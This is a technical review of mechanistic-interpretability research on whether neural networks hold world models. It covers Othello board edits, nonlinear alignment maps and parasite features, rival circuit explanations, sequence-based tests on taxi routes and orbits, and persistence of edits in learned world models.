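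The legality of an Othello move, by contrast, depends on combinations of discs. A network that follows the rules must have large interactions between squares, so the 2.62% doesn't justify skipping joint edits on a board. The missing cases are also hard to estimate from single patches. When Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to the single-patch data and used it to predict T, its typical error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for assuming that T was zero.

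### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

Rival explanations also arise when researchers search for the part of an activation that holds a variable. DAS normally searches among rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, it can match any suitable network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

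The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a countable set, as finite texts do, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. It also assumes that, for every output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The network must be large enough, with its layers in a suitable order, to accommodate the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task.

The second and third assumptions make the result plausible. If each activation identifies its input, an unrestricted map can use the activation to compute the value of any variable in any algorithm. After the swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only converts the resulting activation into an answer.

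Sutter and colleagues tested how much this happens in practice, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. The task, taken from the original DAS study, was to decide whether "w equals x" and "y equals z" have the same truth value. With linear maps, the match to the correct algorithm got worse in the third layer, which suggested that the network no longer stored the two equalities separately there. With nonlinear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it was over 80% even for a network with random weights.

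The researchers also tested an algorithm for the names task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched the algorithm to untrained models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. The largest model started to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already solve the task.

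For the rival algorithm that stores only the identity of w, accuracy stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, because the activations seem to contain the necessary information. In another experiment, a map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. If the map had matched the network's own variable for the order of the names, it should have worked on the new names too.

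Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that such a match still counts as an implementation in a minimal sense, since it lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. It may lack explanatory value, though, because a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases, and a contrived map is unlikely to do that. For instance, if a network really compares two pairs of objects by checking each pair for equality, it should also succeed when one pair consists of arrows instead of shapes, provided it can tell the arrows apart.

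For claims about world models, this reply amounts to conceding the main point. If success under intervention is compatible with almost any algorithm, it can't by itself show that a network uses a board. The definition of a world model in the first section avoids this problem by requiring a simple readout from a class fixed in advance. But the conclusion then depends on how simple the readout is, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the right level.

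### What this means for nonlinear probes

A nonlinear probe is less vulnerable than a nonlinear alignment map because it is trained only to read the board, not to make the network produce the right moves. In the original Othello study, the probe did far worse on a network with random weights, so it could not have been computing most of the board itself. The network's later layers also had to turn each edited activation into legal moves. Sutter and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't explain away the effects of those edits.

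The extra flexibility still had a cost, because it hid the fact that the network encodes "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

Studies restricted to linear maps could miss variables, since some networks may encode them in other ways. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store a symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in its magnitude. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model with a nonlinear encoding of a causal variable, so linear maps are a reasonable starting point. If only a nonlinear map succeeds, researchers should check whether an equally flexible map also succeeds on an untrained network or with an algorithm the network cannot be using.

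### Linear maps can join unrelated directions

The second of these checks is necessary even for linear maps. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a grammatical rule that no competent English model follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They trained alignment maps on the language model Pythia-1b to search for a part of the activation that implements this rule. The maps were rotations followed by an adjustment of two coordinates, so they were only slightly more flexible than those of standard DAS.

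The search succeeded. Swapping the supposed variable from a sentence about a man into one about a woman, or the reverse, changed the verb as the false rule predicts. The map had combined a direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects with one that changes the verb's number. Sutter and colleagues call this combination a parasite feature.

One rival explanation resembles the dormant-direction illusion, except that the direction that changes the output can also be active on ordinary inputs. The edited activation may therefore be one the network produces naturally for some other sentence, so a check for unnatural activations could miss the problem.

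The same thing can happen with an algorithm more plausible than the gender rule. A network adding two-digit numbers might compute a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. A search using rotations found no such variable in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, but a search using the slightly more flexible maps did.

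Sutter and colleagues then deleted the two dimensions that the map had used. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. If all digits are equally likely, 45% of additions involve a carry, so losing the carry information should have lowered accuracy sharply. The same carry direction could also be linked to answer changes of other sizes, which have nothing to do with carrying.

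They also propose moving activations around the plane defined by the two coordinates that the map adjusts, and recording how the output changes. For the gender rule and the carry, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the output. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the two directions could be aligned. This supports their interpretation, but the check can't detect every parasite, because unrelated directions need not be at right angles.

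Sutter and colleagues speculate that a probe might also happen to find a direction that affects an unrelated output. Such a coincidence is much less likely to explain a successful board edit, which has to produce the right combination of legal moves, than an edit that only has to flip one verb or digit.

### Many explanations of one small network

An explanation that matches a network perfectly may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to examine every possible circuit, meaning any part of the network that connects the inputs to the output.

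XOR can be computed by several algorithms. One computes "a or b" and "not both", and then checks that both are true. Another computes "a but not b" and "b but not a", and then checks whether either is true. They give the same outputs but use different intermediate variables, so they are different explanations of what happens inside a network that computes XOR.

Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. They also tested two candidate algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfectly accurate mappings onto the network, with some for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the theoretical point that agreement under interventions does not determine where a network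 represents each variable.

Some of the 85 circuits probably differ by only a few connections, so these numbers overstate how many fundamentally different explanations there are. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to four gates. A network that must predict all of a board's legal moves has many more outputs to get right but is also far larger, so it is unclear whether it has fewer explanations.

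If the explanations that survive the tests all use an encoded board but disagree about which units check each line, their disagreement undermines a claim to have found the network's algorithm for legal moves, but not the claim that the network uses a board. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

### Why a used representation can resist editing

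Failed edits also have rival explanations. Suppose a network has two copies of a fact and either is enough to produce the answer. If we remove the copies in the four-point test and score a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, T = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Single edits also had no effect in the F5 example, but there both discs had to change and T was 1.

Compensation can also hide a component's effect. Suppose components A and B produce values a and b, the output is a + b, and B responds to A so that b = 4 − a. If a is originally 2, then b is also 2 and the output is 4. Setting a to zero raises b to 4, so the output stays at 4 even though A was supplying half of it. If b is held at 2 while a is set to zero, the output falls to 2, which reveals A's contribution.

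The small drop in accuracy after deleting the supposed carry dimensions is open to the same doubt. Sutter and colleagues point out that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so the researchers treat the result as strong evidence but not proof that the model doesn't need those dimensions. Grant and colleagues also note that redundant and combined effects are hard to enumerate with current methods.

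*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that a search using Boundless DAS failed to find a carry variable in two versions of a language model. On new four-digit problems, the activation swap produced the exact expected answer 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other. The rates were similarly low on the problems used to choose the intervention, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting can't be the main explanation. The models may have no separate carry variable, or they may encode it nonlinearly or keep another copy at a different layer or token.

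A failed edit is more informative if researchers first show that the same method works on a fact the network is known to use at that layer. They should then edit all the likely copies together and hold later components fixed so they can't compensate for the edit. If the output still doesn't change, the case against the representation is much stronger. Baldwin's edits to player type don't meet this standard, though repeating them over several layers ruled out some simple forms of recovery.

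### Choosing edits on which rivals disagree

The most direct safeguard is to name the rival explanations before running the experiment and look for an edit on which their predictions differ. An 8×8 board has 2,016 pairs of squares and 41,664 groups of three, so testing every combination in many positions takes a lot of compute, but most combinations are unnecessary. If the rival explanation is that each disc adds a fixed amount to a move's score, researchers can concentrate on pairs such as E5 and D5, where the rules require an effect that the separate contributions can't produce.

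Joint edits, which hold B fixed while A changes or move both independently, can create a combination that never occurs in a real run. The interaction g is also largest away from the states that B would normally reach, so a large response there may be weak evidence about ordinary behaviour. Where possible, researchers should therefore compare the joint edit with a real game in which both discs differ.

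Single and joint edits also have to cover the same range of values. In Kadu and colleagues' data, single patches initially extended beyond the values seen in source prompts, while joint patches did not. With these unequal ranges, joint patching appeared to test at least one interaction less well than single patching in 105 of the 185 runs. When both used the same range, this happened in 9 runs.

When an alignment map is learned, researchers can fix the class of maps in advance and train maps of the same class on an algorithm that the network cannot be using, such as the gender rule. If that algorithm scores as well as the proposed one, the match is no evidence for either. Held-out cases should then change something that the proposed mechanism treats as irrelevant, as the test with new names did. For a board game, researchers could train the map on lines in one part of the board and test it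 on lines elsewhere. A network that applies the same rule everywhere should pass if its encoding has the same form across the board. If each square has its own direction, as the Othello probes suggest, the map would need those directions from separate data for the test to be fair.

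## Tests that follow the state over many steps

A network can predict the right moves just after an edit and still have no coherent world model. The next prediction depends on only part of the board, so it leaves most of the edited position untested, and the changed disc may revert in the network's representation one move later. Ordinary predictions have the same weakness, which researchers have studied most closely in unedited networks by checking their predictions over long sequences of moves.

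### States that differ only after many moves

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate the problem with a simplified version of Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. Nobody wins, and a move is illegal only if its column is full, so the state is just the number of discs in each column. Now take a model that ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, each can hold any number from 0 to 1,000, and the proportion of states without a full column is

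(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

In all these states, every move the model could choose is legal, and it is right more than 99% of the time without tracking any discs.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, shows why a better test needs to check sequences of moves. It applies to systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In the description of such a system with the fewest states, any two states can be separated by some sequence of moves that is legal from one and illegal from the other. That sequence may be long. For one pair of Connect-4 boards, the shortest has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves fail to separate them.

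Vafa and colleagues also prove that a model recovers the whole system if it predicts exactly the legal moves after every possible history. So single-move tests are enough for a perfect model, but a model can predict single moves almost perfectly while getting almost nothing right about the states.

### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues test the states themselves by comparing the continuations that the model accepts after each of two histories, such as two lists of moves. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above a threshold, here 0.01.

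The compression test uses two histories that lead to the same state, so the same continuations are legal after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 1 if the model accepts all of them and 0 if it rejects any.

The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, q₁ and q₂. The boundary between them is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂. The model has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations it accepts after the first history but not after the second. The test produces two scores:

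recall = the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second

precision = the share of the model's boundary that is really legal from q₁ and illegal from q₂

The Connect-4 model accepts everything, so it never tells two boards apart and its recall is zero.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys between real pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan. Each sequence gives the start, the destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "east". The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after street lengths were randomly altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

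The networks were good at the task. On new pairs of start and destination, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The networks also scored high on both usual tests for a world model, but not on the new tests.

| Training routes | Top next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
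| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network shows why long continuations matter. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn, but fell to 50% when they compared longer continuations.

The low distinction scores of the other two networks are weaker evidence against an internal map. Even a network with a perfect map would do badly on this test if it always took the shortest route, because it would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. Poor compression scores are harder to explain this way, since the shortest route from an intersection doesn't depend on how the car got there.

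The researchers also reconstructed a street map from each network's routes. Their algorithm adds a false street only when a route can't fit the real map. The random-walk network's map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to a set of correct routes so that the share of faulty routes matched the network's. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors are not just occasional slips. However, the control may not match the number of mistakes in each faulty route, and a network that has gone wrong once may go wrong again on the same route.

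The practical consequences appeared when the researchers added detours, replacing the network's turn at each step with a random legal one with some fixed probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the shortest-route network's proportion of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it was below 10%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of its turns were replaced. Its training data included many unusual routes, while the shortest-route network's included none.

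Language models of the time had a similar gap. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle for three people when the clues fixed the arrangement. But in 79% of compression tests, it accepted a further statement after one set of clues and rejected the same statement after an equivalent set.

### The two Othello networks

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The two networks had scored about equally on the usual tests.

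| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours | Valid games, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 66% | 5% | 1% |

For the network trained on random games, this agrees with the editing experiments, and the two kinds of evidence complement each other. The edits show that the network responds to its encoded board, but they show this for only one move. The compression score shows that the network makes the same predictions for the rest of the game when different move orders lead to the same board, but not how it does this internally. For chess, Davis and colleagues could only infer this consistency from the similarity of activations.

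The championship network's compression score of zero needs more careful interpretation. For random games, legal moves have probabilities well above 0.01 and illegal ones well below it. A network that predicts human play gives many legal but poor moves a probability close to the threshold, so a tiny difference between two histories can make it accept a move after one and reject it after the other. Thirty continuations of about 50 moves each contain about 1,500 chances for this to happen. If it happened independently at only 0.1% of moves, a pair would pass with a probability of 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 22%. In real games, the order of moves can also give information, such as how strong the players are, so even an ideal predictor might make different predictions after the two histories.

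The detours don't depend on a threshold, but their results are also less clear than they look. If the network's usual rate of illegal top choices, 5.17%, applied independently to every move, a game with 54 of its own moves would be fully legal only 6% of the time (0.9483⁵⁴). Vafa and colleagues found about the same rate with 10% detours. The network's perfect score without detours may come from a single familiar game, because a network that always plays its top choice from the start plays the same game every time. But with 50% detours, the network makes only about 30 moves of its own, so its usual error rate would leave around 20% of games valid. Only 1% were, so unusual positions did make the network worse.

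The results of the edits on the championship network are consistent with this. Many squares affected each of its predictions, which could mean that it represents the board poorly or that it has learned strategy. The sequence tests somewhat favour the first explanation, mainly because of the detour results.

### What a network generalises from a few examples

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same kind of network uses a world model when it learns a new task from little data, as it should if training has given it one.

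Their method, the inductive bias probe, assigns a random label of 0 or 1 to each board. The researchers fine-tune the network, or train it further, on 100 labelled examples and record its predictions for other games. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction, and two games that reach different boards should often get different ones. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. "Before" refers to networks that started from random weights when they learned the labels, and "after" to networks that had first learned to predict Othello moves. The LSTM and Mamba networks, like the RNN, carry a memory from move to move instead of reprocessing the whole game.

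| Network | Same board, before and after | Different boards, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 and 0.63 | 0.99 and 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.68 and 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 and 0.70 | 0.84 and 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 and 0.68 | 0.93 and 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.69 |

After learning Othello, most of the five networks were better at treating identical boards alike, though the transformer was not, and all five were worse at telling different boards apart. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group boards by their legal next moves. In support, they found that networks were worse at telling two boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves. They also fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained mistakes, but the legal moves on these incorrect boards frequently matched those on the real ones.

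This finding matters for board edits because a score based on the next move can't detect errors in discs that don't affect that move. But the labelling test may be too harsh. The labels are random, so two boards that differ in one disc are as likely to have opposite labels as two that have nothing in common. A network that encodes each square separately, as the linear probes suggest, would give similar boards similar predictions, and the test counts this as a failure to separate them. The games in the Othello test were also all reorderings of a single ten-move opening, so many of the boards were probably similar. Boards with the same legal moves may simply have more discs in common than boards with different legal moves.

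### Orbits and gravity

The best-known result in the 2025 study concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the next positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (R² is the share of the variation that predictions explain). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law behind its answers. The true law is

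F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was cos(sin(0.48/m₁)), which doesn't even contain the distance. The same procedure recovered the right law from a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities as input.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that fine-tuning destroyed what it was supposed to measure. They repeated the experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen network. On new kinds of solar system, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw input and 0.05 for the fully fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning had also weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance.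 Internò and colleagues blame the fine-tuning data, in which the star's mass never varied.

In another of their tests, fine-tuning raised the score instead. None of their networks had learned to predict a simulated supernova well, and probes on the frozen networks predicted its energy with a correlation of about 0.2 at most. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.71, presumably because the network learned the task during fine-tuning. So the score after fine-tuning can be too high as well as too low.

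Uniform star masses can explain only part of the original result. Vafa and colleagues used our solar system for one experiment, but they searched for the force law after fine-tuning on about 9,000 systems with varied stars. The two studies' findings are also compatible, because they measure different things. A probe on a frozen network shows that the network encodes something close to the force, while the fine-tuning experiment shows that the network doesn't use this encoding when it learns a new task.

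*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the form of the input and the length of the history. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and the input did not indicate which tokens represented nearby coordinates. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the released network's token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances well.

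Liu and colleagues therefore trained smaller transformers on continuous coordinates, with some noise added so that the networks learned to correct their own errors. What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Predicting the next position with Newton's laws takes only the last two positions, which give the velocity. With 100 positions, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past, as Kepler did, and continue along it. The networks with long histories also predicted better. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's laws because it has a different but good model of orbits. Liu and colleagues rely on probes alone, which don't show which quantities their networks actually use. History length also matters for edits,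 because a network with access to the whole past has less need to carry a state forward.

### One edit followed by many predictions

None of these tests changes a network's activations. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine such a change with a long sequence of predictions. They study three "world models" in the reinforcement-learning sense. DIAMOND generates each image from the previous four, DreamerV3 carries a recurrent memory from step to step, and STORM is a transformer that reads a stored history of its own internal states. The team tested each one on Crafter (a survival game), Cartpole (balancing a pole on a cart) and CoinRun (a platform game).

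After some real observations, a network makes four predictions of its own and then receives one intervention. It makes eight further predictions without help, each based on the ones before. A second run has the same actions and random noise but no intervention. If q(h) is the accuracy of the prediction h steps after the intervention, the two main scores are

immediate gain = q_edited(0) − q_unedited(0)

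sustained gain = average of q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h) for h = 1 to 8

The researchers compare a reference patch with ten other methods. The reference patch inserts the activation that the network computes from the real observation at that moment. The other methods, which include probe directions and a version of DAS, have to infer a correction without that activation. The table gives gains in percentage points.

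| Network and task | Reference patch, immediate | Reference patch, sustained | Best inferred edit, sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
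| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The reference patch had a lasting benefit in all nine cases, though it was usually smaller than at the start. In one STORM example, the patch raised accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0% with the patch and 61.3% without it, so the benefit had shrunk from 24.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

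The inferred edits did much worse, even though the last column favors them by reporting the best of ten results on the test cases. Most of their effects were small, and many were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Of 90 combinations of method, network and task, 68 did worse on the test cases than on the cases used to tune them, and 25 went from helpful to harmful. Random edits of the same size had little effect. Giving an edit the reference patch's direction while keeping its size helped in some cases, so those edits had pointed the wrong way. In others it barely helped, so those edits were too weak.

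Yao and colleagues then looked for the part of each network that carries the effect forward. One step after the intervention, they restored a single component to its value in the unedited run. In DIAMOND, restoring the newest image removed most of the later effect. In DreamerV3, the recurrent memory carried the effect, and in STORM, both the current internal state and the stored history did.

The DIAMOND result shows that a lasting change in the output doesn't always mean the network has kept the edited state internally. The network has no memory apart from its recent images, so the edit changed one image and that image changed the next. Altering the first image directly could have had the same effect.

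Training an edit for its later effects can help. A version of the editing method LoReFT was trained to reduce errors over the next four steps instead of the current one. The sustained gain for DIAMOND rose from 0.32 to 3.24 points on Cartpole but fell from 0.39 to −1.17 on CoinRun. The new version did better than the original in three of the nine cases at the moment of the edit, in five over eight steps, and in six at the end of a 24-step run.

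### Sending a collision down another course

RolloutFaith measures whether an edit brings predictions closer to what really happened. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, try to make a network predict a different course of events, which is closer to flipping a disc. Their recurrent network has a 192-number memory and predicts the motion of two circular objects that can collide in a box. They aim to change one object's velocity in that memory once and have the network predict the resulting motion for 12 steps without further observations.

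To find the edit, they ran the network on 1,024 pairs of trajectories that were identical until one velocity component changed. They subtracted the original memory from the changed one in each pair and found the few directions that best captured these differences. A linear formula then predicts how far to move along each direction from the objects' current state and the requested change. The edit is

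z′ = z + Uc

where z is the memory, the columns of U are the chosen directions and c holds the predicted amounts. One or two directions were not enough. Four were the fewest that passed, among the numbers they tried.

They settled the procedure before applying it to three newly trained networks, and refitted U and the formula for each. A network passed if all the criteria were met in at least 80% of cases without a collision and at least 80% of cases where the original course included one.

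| New network | No collision | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three networks passed, which was the target Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of equal size failed in all three networks, and edits meant for the wrong object or time didn't produce the intended course either. The collision cases are the most informative because the edit specifies only a velocity, so the network has to compute whether and how the objects will now collide.

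Liu and Chen estimate that only 2% to 3% of the effect remained in the four directions after one step, and the rest had spread through the memory. The four directions therefore provide a way to change the network's state but are not the state itself.

They also tried to edit positions. All three development networks passed the basic test of their later course after the edit, but they also passed it with a random edit or no edit, so passing did not show that the edit had worked. The shifts in position were perhaps too small to move the objects outside the test's tolerance.

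A more important limitation is that the training data included trajectories with sudden changes of velocity, so the network had been trained to continue from the kind of change that the edit imitates. The experiment shows that a single edit can trigger a correct sequence of predictions, but not that it would do so in a network trained only on trajectories without such changes.

### Following an edited board through a game

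Researchers could run the same test on an edited Othello board. They would flip a disc once, then add moves to the game. After each move, they would update the edited board by the rules and compare its legal moves with the network's predictions.

The researcher should choose moves that are legal on both the original and the edited board. If the network picked its own, it would soon play one that is legal only on the edited board. That move would then be part of the input and could influence later predictions, much as the altered image did in DIAMOND, even if the edited disc had reverted.

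Suppose the edit turns the black disc on D4 white in the opening position. Black then plays E3 and White plays F5. Both moves are legal with or without the edit.

| Moves after the edit | Legal next if the edit lasts | Legal next if the disc reverts |
|---|---|---|
| None | C3, C5, E3 | C5, D6, E3, F4 |
| E3 | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 | D3, F3, F5 |
| E3, F5 | C4, C5, C6, E6, G6 | C6, D6, E6, F6, G6 |

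The standard experiment checks only the top row. A real test should also include sequences that flip the edited disc, to check that the network updates it correctly.

For comparison, one would need the same moves with no edit, with an edit to another disc, and, where possible, in a real game that reaches the edited board. If q(h) now measures how well the predictions fit the edited board after h moves, the share of the possible effect that remains is

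(q_edited(h) − q_unedited(h)) / (q_real(h) − q_unedited(h))

A value near 1 at every step would be strong evidence that the network keeps the changed disc and applies the rules to it.

A low value would be much harder to interpret in a transformer, which can recompute the board from the original list of moves. Attention can still read the edited vector, but only in layers after the edit. If the edit comes after layer 4 of an eight-layer network, the next token can read the edited board in layer 5, the token after that can read the updated result in layer 6, and so on. This chain runs out of layers after four moves. Later tokens could instead attend directly to the edited vector and apply all the moves since, but ordinary training doesn't require this, because the full list of moves gives the same answer.

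A disc that reverts is therefore weak evidence against a coherent world model. The network may compute a correct board after every move without using the board it computed for the previous move, and the compression score of 0.98 is what we would expect from such a network.

Repeating the edit at every new token would keep the disc in place, but the researcher would have to supply the updated board each time, and the test is supposed to examine the network's own updates. Replacing all the stored vectors with those from another game would just make the network continue that game. Editing the disc in the middle layers of all earlier tokens is a better compromise, though new tokens could still get information about the original moves through the early layers. Blocking attention to those moves would prevent this, but it would also put the network in a situation that never occurred in training.

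If an edit did last, the restoration method from RolloutFaith could show why. The researcher would restore the edited vectors to their original values after the first new move. If later predictions then matched the original game again, the network must have been reading the edited board from those vectors.

The test would be easier to interpret in the recurrent networks that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello in 2025. An RNN or a Mamba network can't access earlier moves directly, so it has to store any information about the board in its memory. If an edited disc reverted, that would mean the network had failed to keep the edit. The result would apply only to those networks, because a transformer trained on the same games may not maintain a board state from move to move.

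## Reverse-engineering how the state is computed and used

Even an edit that lasted through a whole game would not show that the network relies on its encoded board in ordinary games. Circuit analysis can test this by finding the attention heads and neurons that write the board into the residual stream or read it from there, then removing them during ordinary games.

Suppose a legal move needs a logit of 3 to rank above every illegal move. Neurons that read the encoded board add 4, and a shortcut that ignores the board adds another 4. An edit that makes the board neurons contribute −4 brings the total to 0, so the move falls below the threshold, as it should on the edited board. But deleting the board neurons during an ordinary game leaves the logit at 4, which is still above the threshold, so the edit can succeed even though the network doesn't need the encoded board to rank the move correctly.

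### Legal moves that come before the board

If the Othello network works out the board and then derives the moves from it, the complete board should appear in an earlier layer than the moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg checked this by running their linear probes at every layer and recording the earliest layer where the probes classified all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's final matrix to each layer's activation, as if the network ended there, and recorded the earliest layer where the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

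They suggest that the network contains several circuits, including simpler ones for endgames. An endgame circuit might combine the facts that a square is empty and that the player's own discs surround it. They also suggest that early layers might make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board. The predictions do improve gradually. The top move is legal 78.5% of the time after the first layer and 99.9% after the last.

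The network could also predict the moves from partial information about the board, because the test is stricter for the board than for the moves. If a probe reads each square correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all 64 right only 53% of the time. The moves, however, become easier to guess as the game goes on. With 30 empty squares and 10 legal moves, a network that can only tell empty squares from occupied ones has about a one in 30 million chance that its top 10 predictions are exactly the legal moves. After 54 moves, only six squares are empty, and if five of them are legal, the chance of getting the top five exactly right is one in six. A probe could already read occupancy with 98.9% accuracy after the first layer's attention heads.

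Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg tried two looser standards for the board, requiring only 90% of the squares to be correct or only those that make each legal move playable. In some endgames, the network still computed the moves before the board met these standards. This is evidence against the simplest partial-board explanation, in which the network has already computed exactly the squares it needs. But a move can be legal along several lines, and the network needs only one of them. It might also combine several uncertain readings into a good prediction, whereas the test counts each square as either right or wrong.

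Board edits still worked at this stage, with an average of 0.112 errors over 1,000 positions after move 30. Each failed edit adds at least 2 errors, so at most 56 of the edits can have failed. If the network computed the moves before the board in more than 56 of these positions, which seems likely, some edits must have worked in those positions too. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg conclude that the network still uses its board circuit in endgames.

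The edits show that the network can use the board state to predict moves. However, they changed the activation at many layers, so they would also have altered any partial board information that a shortcut uses. Editing only after the layer where the predicted moves are already right would be more informative, because it would show whether later layers revise those moves. Deleting the board directions at the same point in ordinary games would then show whether the network relies on them.

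An experiment in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* comes close to this. After layer 5, the researchers deleted the two directions that determine a probe's reading of a square, then trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three possible answers. So there was no second linear copy of the board at that layer and token, which rules out one kind of redundancy. However, the experiment did not measure how the deletion affected the model's moves.

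### A board assembled from local rules

Tracing how the network computes the board is possible because the residual stream is a sum. If v is the probe's direction for "C4 is mine" and the activation x is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on, then

v · x = v · c₁ + v · c₂ + …

so each attention head and neuron has a definite share in the reading. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* applies this to one moment in one game. After the first layer, the probe was undecided about who owned C4, and after the second it correctly gave the disc to the opponent. The second layer's feed-forward part contributed −0.77 to the "mine" reading, its attention heads +0.19, and everything earlier −0.07.

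Much of the feed-forward contribution came from a single neuron. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the readings of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule is reasonable because a move at the edge often traps discs along that line, and those discs then belong to the player who just moved.

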